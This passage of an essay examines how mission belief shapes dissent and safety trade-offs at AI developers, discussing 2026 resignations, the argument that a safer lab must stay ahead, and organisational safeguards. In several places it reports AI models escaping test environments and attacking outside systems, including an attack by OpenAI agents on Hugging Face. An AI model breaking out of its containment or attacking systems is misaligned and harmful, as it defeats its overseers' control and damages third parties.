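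The signatories began by saying that they believed AI could bring enormous benefits, then raised its dangers without rejecting the mission. This is roughly what Packer would expect of committed members who think their group is going wrong.

All four of the letter's signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. The only current employee to give his name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who said he had no particular warning to give about his employer. OpenAI replied that it agreed on the importance of rigorous debate and already had an anonymous hotline. The letter shows that some believers were prepared to dissent, but that those still at OpenAI did not feel safe doing so openly, only weeks after the company had withdrawn the threat to their equity.

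### Doubts that lost the argument

Staff sometimes keep quiet about their doubts for reasons other than fear. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Ivan Vendrov (2026) describes his time at the company from late 2022, when he took a junior job there and it had about forty people in its office, to May 2023. By November 2022 he had lost motivation. He had hoped to help decide how the company could put its models to good use, but found that it had mostly settled on work such as automating customer support, to pay for bigger models and more research. He also could not see how its approach to making models safe would work for much more powerful ones.

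"I swallow my doubts," he writes. He did so because his colleagues were brilliant, the research was empirical, and the leaders were "very responsive to criticism". He also knew he tended to be too fond of his own grand theories. In December a friend told him he was obviously unhappy, and he agreed, but he could not win any of the arguments. He decided he needed to work harder and find better evidence.

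Nobody in this account threatens Vendrov, and the leaders seem to have been sincere. One co-founder complained that a surprise sushi dinner set the wrong tone, since they were not there to get rich. Deferring to able colleagues who have thought longer about a problem can be reasonable, and a new employee who trusted every hunch over their arguments would be hard to work with. Vendrov may also have been wrong about the research.

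Settling doubts by debate has a weakness, though. If a company has hired people who find the case for its strategy convincing, they will have rehearsed that case many times, and a newcomer with a vague objection has to answer all of them. The newcomer will probably lose the argument even if the objection has merit. To find out whether it does, the company could ask one of its best arguers to help develop it. Otherwise even responsive leaders may never hear the objection in a form they can respond to.

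A shared purpose can narrow what people discuss. At lunch, someone said that they were all there because they worried about existential risk. A teammate replied that some of them just thought the technology was cool. After an awkward pause, the first speaker nodded and they changed the subject. The teammate faced no further consequences, but newcomers can learn from such a pause what people there prefer to hear.

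Vendrov warns readers not to treat the memoir as a description of what Anthropic is like. He wrote down very little at the time and gives the gist of conversations from memory. He chose emotionally intense moments, partly because he could share them without breaching the spirit of his confidentiality agreements. He quotes some journal entries from the period, but the remark about swallowing doubts is a later reconstruction. Anthropic has also grown enormously since then.

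In his more speculative companion essay, *Anthropic are the Good Guys*, Vendrov (2026) argues that the company pursues power as long as this does not make it look bad, above all to its own staff. He adds that it has made serious sacrifices to live up to a good image and that many people there sincerely pursue the good. If he is right, staff who want to think well of themselves could restrain the company as well as excuse it. He has no direct knowledge of the company's more recent decisions, and much of the essay is about what he imagines its founders were thinking.

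### Two resignations in 2026

Jacob Coxon worked for three years on training new models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. According to Philbrick (2026), he moved because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. On 8 September 2026 he resigned in a post on X, which Revkin (2026) reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*. "Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote, accusing both of racing to build AI that improves itself. He thought many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed what was at stake. In his view, people at Anthropic understood it well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to build self-improving AI first.

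The timing cost him money. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, but he had just criticised OpenAI at least as severely, so the post seems unlikely to have been an attempt to profit from those shares.

Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He feared that it would, because companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. His resignation is therefore a warning about incentives from someone who briefly worked there, not evidence that Anthropic had broken its own rules. He described "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China that could help justify pushing ahead. Uneasy conformity seems most likely in such an atmosphere, because an outside threat gives people with doubts a good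 reason to go along.

The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) that neither company immediately answered requests for comment, and that Anthropic had recently promised to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict.

David Robinson left OpenAI a few weeks later. According to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, he had worked there for three and a half years, overseen the safety reports for 12 product launches and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for dangerous capabilities. He explained his reasons in The Atlantic. That summer OpenAI's models had escaped from test environments and attacked outside systems, which Robinson blamed on how quickly and flexibly people worked. He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, where several layers of protection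 keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes Robinson describing his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who "try to make good choices". He was harsher about the organisation, telling NPR that its "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). Both can be true, because people who mean well may still not know how to run a hazardous laboratory. If Robinson is right, OpenAI's trouble came more from missing expertise than from people excusing themselves because they meant well.

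OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving its live monitoring of models, and making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reports that the company shelved a launch of its Astra model that same week after the model failed OpenAI's own safety tests, which gives the last claim some support. OpenAI addressed the kind of failure Robinson had cited and did not attack his motives, whereas Babylon had attacked Watkins's. It said less about his main complaint, that the company moved too fast from one launch to the next.

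Robinson fits Packer's description of a loyal dissenter better than Coxon does. He was one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees and had built part of its safety system. Coxon had only recently joined Anthropic, and he seems to have been committed to safe AI development but not especially to the company. Both men made their criticism public only as they left. What Robinson said inside the company during those 12 launches, and how managers answered, would be much better evidence of how OpenAI treats dissent.

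### Colleagues who agreed and stayed

After Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), wrote publicly that Coxon was correct and that staff really did believe AI could kill everyone. He put the chance of that above 10% within a decade. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes him as adding that Anthropic was "trying its best" but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

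Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees at AI companies were more worried. He said the companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

Two senior employees agreed with a critic within about a day, under their own names, while their employer was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anything similar would be hard to find at Theranos, where managers drove out laboratory staff who reported bad results. Hubinger's remark that there was no plan is particularly striking because it concerns the work he is responsible for.

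Still, the two men endorsed only part of what Coxon had written. Many people at Anthropic think AI might kill everyone, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given similar warnings, so saying this there breaks no norm. Coxon's more challenging point was that the company should not be taking the gamble at all. Hubinger's "correct" might cover that too, but the passage that follows is about the size of the risk and the lack of a plan, and he did not call on Anthropic to stop.

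An organisation can therefore be very open to one kind of criticism and much less open to another. At a company founded on fear of AI, voicing worry about AI shows commitment. An Anthropic employee who thought the danger was exaggerated, or that the company should close, might find it harder to speak up. Vendrov's lunch is weak evidence of this, from a time when the company was tiny.

### How much open dissent proves

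Sincere belief in a mission does not silence everyone who holds it. Kokotajlo, Coxon and Robinson all spoke out because they took the mission seriously. Nolan reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models, signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to slow down automated AI development.

A more modest claim is that belief makes each person with doubts somewhat less likely to voice them. Counting dissenters cannot refute this, because nobody knows how many others kept quiet. The letter suggests that most people who shared the signatories' concerns were willing to speak if there were 2,000 of them, but not if there were 10,000. A comparison with 2024, when the four OpenAI employees hid their names, doesn't settle the question either. The later signatories were part of a much larger group and had just seen models break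 out of tests and attack real systems. Packer would expect more dissent when the harm becomes easier to see, even if belief discouraged it just as much as before.

Researchers at these companies also have a freedom to speak out that few other employees have. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, explains that the best of them are so scarce that some have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. They use X to criticise company policy, apparently with some effect. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees also say they helped move the company from resisting regulation to supporting bills in Illinois and California.

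OpenAI told Curi that it welcomed internal debate but that its policy depended on how quickly the technology was advancing. Executives were also responding to a political backlash, so the researchers may be taking too much of the credit. Even if they deserve the credit, their bargaining power could explain their openness just as well as their commitment does. It would be better to compare them with staff who believe in the mission just as strongly but are easy to replace, such as recruiters, contractors or Crisis Text Line's volunteers.

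On 1 October OpenAI dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, and said they had broken the "deep level of trust" needed to keep its systems safe. Curi treats the dismissals as a sign of how much dissent the company will tolerate. That may be unfair, since a company with dangerous technology has to protect its secrets, and the public does not know what the three did. Their colleagues may not know either, and if they cannot tell whether the three were dismissed for leaking or for criticising, they will probably be more careful about both.

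The evidence best fits the idea that belief changes what people are willing to say. It seems to make them more ready to object, as the zookeepers did, when the organisation betrays its purpose, and perhaps slower to object when they have begun to doubt the purpose itself or the strategy for achieving it. Vendrov had doubts of this second kind and kept most of them to himself.

### Leaving or staying

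On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, urged safety-minded staff to resign in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. The economist Albert Hirschman had examined the choice between leaving a declining organisation and staying to complain in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He worried that the members who care most about quality, who are also the most likely to complain, will often leave first. If only the most worried researchers followed Bengio's advice, the companies would keep building AI with staff who were less worried about safety.

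Hirschman also described how staying can go wrong, using the example of officials in President Lyndon Johnson's administration who opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign. Each could believe that things would be worse without him, and that belief grew stronger as the war went on because there was more to prevent. Their colleagues came to treat them as the official doubters and knew in advance what they would say, which made it easy to listen politely and then ignore their objections.

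Hubinger and Marks could end up in that position, or they could be the reason Anthropic changes course. It depends on whether their objections ever alter a decision, such as delaying a model or stopping a training run, and outsiders can rarely see that. Staff who stay can also threaten to leave, which gives executives who fear losing scarce researchers a reason to listen to them. A researcher who resigns can no longer make that threat, but may make it more believable when a colleague does. Bengio's advice therefore looks stronger if many people follow it together, or if each publicly explains why they are leaving, than if worried staff leave quietly one at a time and believers replace them.

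## The argument that the safer AI developer must stay ahead

People who fear AI and still help to build it often say that someone else would build it anyway, with less care. Samuel Marks named fear of less responsible competitors as one reason AI companies keep developing it. If this argument is right, a careful company may sometimes have to weaken a safeguard to stay ahead, because falling behind would put a more dangerous company in the lead.

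The argument could be correct, but that depends on how dangerous the rivals are, and a company that wants to lead has a motive to see them as dangerous.

### From Google to OpenAI to Anthropic

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk to say he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was almost certainly no. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Altman, Musk and several others founded OpenAI that December.

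The email came out in Musk's later lawsuit against Altman, along with others that show how much the founders feared DeepMind. Musk wrote of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. Two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, mentioned Musk's concern that DeepMind's head could create an "AGI dictatorship". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly any mental task a person can.) Altman did plan a safeguard, telling Musk in an email that OpenAI itself published that the bylaws would require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

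These emails are fairly good evidence that the founders were sincere, since they wrote about the danger in private as well as in public. Still, Altman was trying to win over a rich backer who already distrusted Google, so he had a reason to mention the danger.

The founders soon used the same argument against one another. In a 2017 dispute over who should control OpenAI, Brockman and Sutskever reminded Musk that the aim was to avoid an AGI dictatorship, and said it would be a bad idea to create a structure in which he could become a dictator. They told Altman they had not been able to fully trust his judgement. Musk left the board in 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

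OpenAI's 2018 charter said that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of AI to influence the technology's effect on society, because advocacy alone would not be enough. But it also said that if a careful project that shared OpenAI's values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping.

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough, and because they did not trust those leaders with such a powerful technology. Some former employees said that personal conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei also played a part. Anthropic's founders were making roughly the same criticism of OpenAI that OpenAI's founders had made of Google.

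The founders may have been right to be suspicious. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that several witnesses at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, including the former board members Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, said there had been concerns about Altman's truthfulness. But anyone who starts a company because the leading developer seems unsafe also adds a competitor. Google had one such competitor in 2015 and three by 2023. Other companies might have entered anyway, so it is hard to say how much the founders' distrust sped up AI.

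### How much risk a lead is worth

The argument has three premises. Someone will build very powerful AI soon, whatever any one company does. Whoever leads will have a lot of influence over how dangerous it is. And our company would be safer in the lead than its rivals. It seems to follow that the company should accept some extra risk to stay ahead, but the premises do not say how much. A compromise is worth making only if:

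gain in the chance of leading × (rival's risk − own risk) > risk the compromise adds

A company's "risk" here is the probability of a catastrophe if that company leads.

Suppose a company weakens a safeguard and becomes ten percentage points more likely to lead. It estimates the risk of catastrophe at 10% if it leads and 20% if its rival does. In 1,000 such races, the company now leads 100 that the rival would have led, which reduces the expected number of catastrophes in those 100 from 20 to 10. Preventing 10 catastrophes in 1,000 races lowers the overall risk by one percentage point, so weakening the safeguard is worthwhile if it adds less risk than that.

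If the rival's risk is really 12%, the same compromise prevents only two catastrophes in 1,000 races, and the company should accept no more than 0.2 percentage points of added risk.

| Rival's risk (own risk 10%) | Most added risk that a ten-point gain justifies |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1 point |
| 15% | 0.5 points |
| 12% | 0.2 points |
| 10% | None |
| 8% | None; the rival should lead |

If the company misjudges the risk from its rival by eight percentage points, its answer will be wrong by a factor of five, and nobody can estimate these risks that precisely. The answer therefore depends heavily on how much the company distrusts its rivals.

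The added risk also includes any effect on the pace of the race. If one company releases a model early, its rivals may test theirs less, which raises the risk no matter who leads. If this effect alone adds half a percentage point, the increase is acceptable when the rival's risk is 20%, but more than twice the limit when the rival's risk is 12%.

The condition depends on how much more careful one company is than the other, not on the overall danger of AI. If two companies each carry a 40% risk, the danger is enormous, but neither would make the world safer by beating the other. Someone who is terrified of AI may overlook this and feel that the careful company has to win.

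Rivals can also apply the same reasoning to each other. Suppose two companies are equally likely to lead and each carries a risk of 15%, but each believes that its own risk is 10% and the other's is 20%. Each makes a compromise that adds 0.8 points to the overall risk, which it considers worthwhile because it expects to become ten points more likely to lead. They cannot both become more likely to lead, so the gains cancel out and the overall risk rises from 15% to 16.6%. Neither company would notice a mistake, since each could say that it would have fallen behind if it had done nothing.

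### Shaya Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 and came to lead a team that built infrastructure for its researchers. He resigned in about August 2026. That November, he wrote in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) that he had left partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it.

Zarkesh believes his former colleagues are sincere. He thinks Anthropic selects for altruistic people and that Amodei cares immensely about the world. But he worries that people who think their company will do more good than its competitors have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier to justify compromises on safety. He was disturbed by "how high the bar seemed to be" for any decision that might make Anthropic fall behind.

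He writes that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do research on making AI more capable at all. Later it aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding up its advance. Eventually, he writes, it came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as desirable.

In the most original part of the letter, Zarkesh worries that Anthropic has an incentive to keep a low opinion of its rivals, especially Altman and OpenAI. Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely by saying that it does not trust others to lead, so a kinder view of them would make its own speed harder to defend. By the figures above, lowering the estimate of a rival's risk from 20% to 12% removes four-fifths of the justification for both past and future compromises.

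Zarkesh thinks the incentive also affects individuals. He found it "deeply unsettling" to consider that work he was proud of might have made the world worse, and he says he did not appreciate the extent of his motivated reasoning until he left. He called the company's culture a "hive mind" while he worked there, according to *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese technology site's summary of a Business Insider report on the letter.

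Few insiders have described this kind of reasoning in themselves so openly. But people who resign also have a reason to conclude they were right to leave, and Zarkesh became more convinced after hundreds of conversations with people outside the company. An incentive to distrust rivals does not prove the distrust is excessive, because OpenAI might deserve it.

Zarkesh praises Anthropic's alignment research, its work on regulation and its precedents for transparency, and he counts its recent decision to delay a training run as a meaningful sacrifice. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November, so Zarkesh presumably added that praise when he updated his 26 November letter on 1 December, even though it weakened his case.

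Zarkesh also thinks OpenAI made a gesture of trust when it published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text. AI companies normally guard these figures closely, and he hopes companies could use them to agree on a pace. He admits they are only a rough guide to how much harm a model can do, and that OpenAI may expect to benefit from a scheme based on them.

### What happened to the commitments

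Anthropic's early statements support the middle stage of Zarkesh's history. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, a March 2023 essay, the company said it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and that in 2022 it had used its first Claude model for safety research instead of releasing it. Zarkesh joined later, so he did not see this period himself.

The final stage is harder to check. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of nine criticisms of Anthropic published by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. The list includes heavy spending on computing to speed up AI research, and the company's own figure that Claude leads 26% of AI development tasks. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and predated his September call for a slower pace, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in which he wrote that companies must pursue self-improvement "very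 carefully, if at all". Zarkesh's account therefore fits Anthropic's earlier conduct better than it fits its chief executive's current statements.

Zarkesh's clearest example of a weakened safeguard is Anthropic's promise to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. The company made this promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. Calvin says that the third version, adopted in 2026, abandoned the company's commitment to slow or stop on its own when it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility, so both sides accept that it happened but disagree about whether it was justified.

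The change follows naturally from the argument for leading. A company that pauses alone may hand the lead to a rival, and if the rival is much more dangerous, the pause makes things worse. But the old promise also served to fix the conditions for stopping in advance, before anyone knew which model or how much revenue would be at stake. Without it, the people who most want Anthropic to lead decide each time whether the danger is great enough to justify stopping.

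His example about customer data is weaker. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains that from 9 June 2026 the company kept prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days to look for misuse, even for business customers who had arranged for it to store nothing. On 1 September it announced a replacement in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026). Customers would hold the data in cloud storage they controlled, and Anthropic's safeguards would still scan for misuse. Until this was ready, eligible customers could again use its Fable models with nothing stored.

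*Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 23 November that customers could now keep the data on their own servers. By then, Anthropic had gone nearly three months without some of the monitoring it had called necessary. Its announcement said that criminals sometimes steal business customers' login details, and that this is hard to detect without monitoring. "Reversal" is a fair word for the interim arrangement, but it fits the final one less well because that system is meant to preserve both privacy and monitoring. The company says it worked out the new system with more than 100 customers, which suggests ordinary commercial pressure. Banks and hospitals dislike having their data stored, and Anthropic would have had reason to respond to that even if it did not believe OpenAI was dangerous.

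Anthropic's decision to delay a training run counts in its favour. The company moved the start of its next model's main training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and the model's alignment. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from model development to safety work (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Amodei called the delay "very substantial", because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

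If he is right about that, Anthropic gave up part of its chance of leading even though it had already dropped the promise that might have required it to. But outsiders can't confirm that the run would otherwise have started in November, and six weeks is short compared with the time alignment research usually takes.

### The "race to the top"

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that careful development is possible and competitors copy it, and he rejects the view that the company is just trying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes. They also compete with it for staff, so Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says those companies almost always become much more interested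 in the practice.

The argument that Anthropic's example makes its rivals safer is better than one based on simple distrust, because it does not require rivals to be reckless. Suppose Anthropic has a 40% chance of leading and its example lowers its rivals' risk by one percentage point. Since a rival leads in the other 60% of cases, the overall risk falls by 0.6 points, which could justify a fair amount of compromise.

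OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety policies similar to Anthropic's within about eight months of its first one, which is some evidence that rivals do copy. But the British government had asked AI companies for such policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so Anthropic may deserve only part of the credit. If Anthropic's promise to pause encouraged others to make promises, dropping it may also encourage them to drop theirs.

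Amodei concedes that the race to the top works better for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that it still works to some extent from behind. If so, only the extra influence gained by leading can justify a compromise made to lead. According to Calvin's list, Anthropic commented after a White House accord on superintelligence that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei's footnote contradicts that comment, and he agreed that the company could have handled this better.

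The case for staying ahead would also weaken if Anthropic succeeded in getting rivals to adopt its safety practices. The risk they pose would approach Anthropic's own, so there would be less to gain from beating them. If this "race to the top" has worked as well as Amodei thinks, Anthropic should now be more willing to fall behind OpenAI than it was in 2021.

Amodei also argues for continuing because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. A company could reasonably think the risk from such a state is much higher than the risk from a rival company, because the state might misuse AI deliberately. But that risk justifies a compromise only if the compromise helps keep the state from leading. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A compromise that helps Anthropic beat OpenAI, when both are ahead of China, does little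 to keep China from leading. It could even help Chinese companies catch up, which Zarkesh says has happened through distillation, the training of one model on another's answers.

### OpenAI's version

OpenAI could make much the same case against Anthropic. OpenAI wrote in its charter that it had to lead to have influence. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), Altman added that releasing systems gradually gives people and institutions time to adapt. That gives a company that cares about safety a reason to build and release models instead of only studying them. A sincere OpenAI employee might well consider gradual release safer than Anthropic's approach.

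OpenAI's leaders now express many of the same worries. According to Fortune (2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called racing towards self-improving AI risky and favoured both a voluntary slowdown and binding rules. Such statements are easy to make, so they should only slightly lower Anthropic's estimate of the risk OpenAI poses. OpenAI's decision to publish its perplexity losses is somewhat better evidence.

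However, Amodei gave the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face as one of his two main reasons for wanting to slow down. He also wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that this one should not be treated as a single company's failure. This was fair to OpenAI, and it implies that the safety gap between the two companies is smaller than the incident alone might suggest.

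Anthropic had not always been so even-handed. Calvin's list includes a letter to Congress in which the company attributed its own models' attacks on outsiders to "misconfiguration" rather than misaligned goals, a claim it later retreated from. A company that blames its own accidents on circumstances and a rival's on the rival's character will conclude that it is safer, whatever the facts are. Partisans in Waytz and colleagues' experiments similarly saw hatred mainly on the other side.

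### Joe Carlsmith's reasons for joining

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent almost seven years at the funder Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models. He explained the decision in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). He estimated a double-digit percentage chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's entire future, and wrote that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely.

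Carlsmith thinks the benefits of advanced AI do not justify such a risk. In his view, the only viable excuse for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else will do it anyway, and a wiser world would not let any company try. He nevertheless guessed, with less confidence than he wanted, that Anthropic does more good than harm. His reason was that AI companies can do useful things that others can't, such as sharing credible evidence of danger, and Anthropic seemed unusually likely to do them.

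Carlsmith did not base his decision on that guess, however. He argues that one person's work can be good even if the company as a whole does harm, and he thought this was true of some people he knew at worse institutions. The argument is reasonable for someone who works on safety, but it gives less support to an engineer whose job is to make the next model more capable, because the main effect of that work is to help the company lead.

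Carlsmith also took precautions against changing his mind for bad reasons. He had published his main views before joining, and he and Anthropic agreed that he could write freely about anything except his work there. He planned to manage his finances so that he could afford to leave or see his shares lose value. These are sensible steps, although he admitted that an "echo-chamber-y" workplace could still affect him.

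He thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race unilaterally, and he wished he were more confident that it would. A reader asked him what conditions would make that the right choice. Anyone who relies on the argument for staying ahead needs to answer that question, because the argument is supposed to stop applying at some point.

### Former allies and new shareholders

Anthropic recruited most of its early employees from the AI safety community, where many people regarded it as an ally. Nolan reports that some prominent figures openly broke with it before it listed on the stock market in November 2026. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told her that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely "to get everyone killed". More than 100 people, including Jacob Coxon, protested outside its headquarters on the day of the listing.

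A company that is careful about safety but far ahead can be more dangerous than a careless one that is far behind, because it is more likely to build the first system that nobody can control. It can also set a pace that other companies try to match. Adler was describing what people he knows believe, so his remark does not show how common the opinion is.

Amodei has not treated such critics consistently. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, Amodei (2026) wrote that "some of the least sensible voices" had dominated debate about AI risk in 2023 and 2024, using quasi-religious language and making demands that the evidence did not support. He acknowledged that many others had been sober and analytical. He was more generous in his reply to Calvin, calling the criticism honest and constructive and admitting that some of Calvin's examples were mistakes. He also wrote that something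 would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size did not face harsh criticism almost every day.

He also listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including its support for California's AI safety law, strict filters against biological weapons and a refusal to sell to China-based companies. Mowshowitz accepts that these were expensive, but thinks other considerations compelled the company to make several of them.

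Such decisions are the best evidence that belief still influences Anthropic, because either money or the mission could explain most of its others. Both are reasons to build a better model and sell it soon, and a company with no mission would also want to lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for the race to slow down. A slowdown that binds everyone could help the leader keep its place. Suspicion of that motive fits the September proposal better than the November delay, which so far binds only Anthropic.

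*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the listing raised $81 billion and valued the company at about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day. Amodei announced the delay eleven days later, when it could no longer reduce the amount raised but could still lower the share price. Anthropic's prospectus had warned that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks, so investors can't easily claim they weren't told.

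Even so, a listed company has more to lose by falling behind, and so do employees who own its shares. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, and former staff told Nolan that it has at times struggled to preserve its safety culture as it has grown. Belief probably explains why the founders started Anthropic and why it has accepted some large costs. It will be harder to attribute each new decision to stay ahead to belief, because staying ahead now also protects a great deal of money.

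### Signs that a company still tests its premise

A company that takes the argument seriously should write down estimates of its own risk and its rivals' risk before each major compromise. The estimates need not be precise, but it matters whether they ever change in a direction that is inconvenient for the company. If the Hugging Face attack made Anthropic's leaders more worried about OpenAI, OpenAI's release of its perplexity losses should have made them at least a little less worried. According to IT之家, Zarkesh complains that Amodei's November essay gave that release a single dismissive sentence. One sentence in a public essay is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders think, but internal estimates from before and after the release would show whether it changed their view.

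The company could also have an outside reviewer rate the seriousness of its own incidents and its rivals', using reports with the companies' names removed. If Anthropic's staff rated OpenAI's incidents as much worse than the reviewer did, and their own as much milder, they would know that they had overestimated the gap between the companies.

A company can also check its past compromises. It made each one expecting a certain amount of help in staying ahead, and after a year it can often see whether it got that much. If the gains are regularly smaller than predicted, the company has been accepting too much risk, even if it was right about its rivals.

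A developer that makes this argument should also say what would make it give up the lead. OpenAI at least tried to do so in its charter, although it reserved the right to decide which projects shared its values. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely, but he gives no threshold, and the condition doesn't cover a rival that turns out to be just as safe.

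The delayed training run may soon provide a test of Anthropic's priorities. Anthropic will extend the delay if its progress on safety and security is not good enough by January, according to *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026). If the run starts on time, outsiders will learn little, because the safety and security work may be finished. If a competitor releases a much stronger model in the meantime and Anthropic still extends the delay, that would be strong evidence that staying ahead does not always come first.

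## Safeguards that make an organisation hear criticism

Safeguards against an organisation's own conviction work only if somebody brings the bad news and somebody with power acts on it. A company can, for example, write down how dangerous it thinks its rivals are and then never look at the figure again. Some safeguards work before a project starts, some work while people are deciding, and some rely on outside inspectors or on staff who have nobody left to tell inside the company. The evidence for them is patchy, and a convinced organisation can weaken any of them without meaning to.

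### Before the work starts

An impact assessment makes a team describe, before a project begins, what it could do to other people. UK data protection law requires one for risky uses of personal data. If the assessment shows a high risk that the organisation cannot reduce, the organisation must consult the Information Commissioner before going ahead, and the Commissioner can forbid the processing. American environmental law is weaker. Federal agencies must study the effects of their projects, but the Supreme Court held in 1989 that the law allows an agency to make an unwise decision as long as it is informed.

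An assessment is weaker if it is finished too late, as when the Royal Free completed its own after handing over the records, or if the risk is rated too low. An organisation has to consult the Commissioner only if it decides for itself that the remaining risk is high, and a team that is sure its app saves lives may sincerely decide that the risk is low. It would help if someone outside the project rated the risk, and if the engineers could not get the data until that person had signed the assessment.

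An organisation can also write down in advance what would make it change course. Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw tested this in 1992 with a simulated business decision. People who had set a minimum target beforehand and agreed to reconsider if they missed it were less likely to keep investing in a failing choice.

In the 1980s many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because irregular beats can precede sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared the drugs with a placebo. Its planners were so confident in the drugs that they planned to test only for benefit. The independent board monitoring the trial added a limit for harm before it saw any results. The trial stopped two of the drugs early, in 1989, after 56 of the 730 patients taking them had died, compared with 22 of 725 on a placebo.

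The board had no stake in the drugs, which probably mattered as much as the written limit. An organisation that applies its own conditions can also rewrite them, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. Sometimes it should, because the original threshold may have been badly chosen. Requiring an outsider to agree to any change would still allow such corrections, but would make it harder to drop a condition just as it starts to constrain the organisation.

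### In the meeting

Many organisations appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the plan. In 2001 Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, and her colleagues tested whether this works as well as real disagreement. Participants considered a personal injury case. In one condition, someone sincerely argued for a minority view. In the other three, an appointed devil's advocate made the same arguments, and the other participants either knew that the advocate privately agreed with the arguments, knew that the advocate disagreed with them, or did not know either way.

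The sincere dissenter prompted more original thinking than any of the three devil's advocates. Playing the role weakened the arguments even when everyone knew the advocate believed them. In related work that year, Nemeth and colleagues found that a devil's advocate could even lead people to think of more arguments for the view they already held. Perhaps people feel they have done their duty to the other side once they have appointed someone to represent it.

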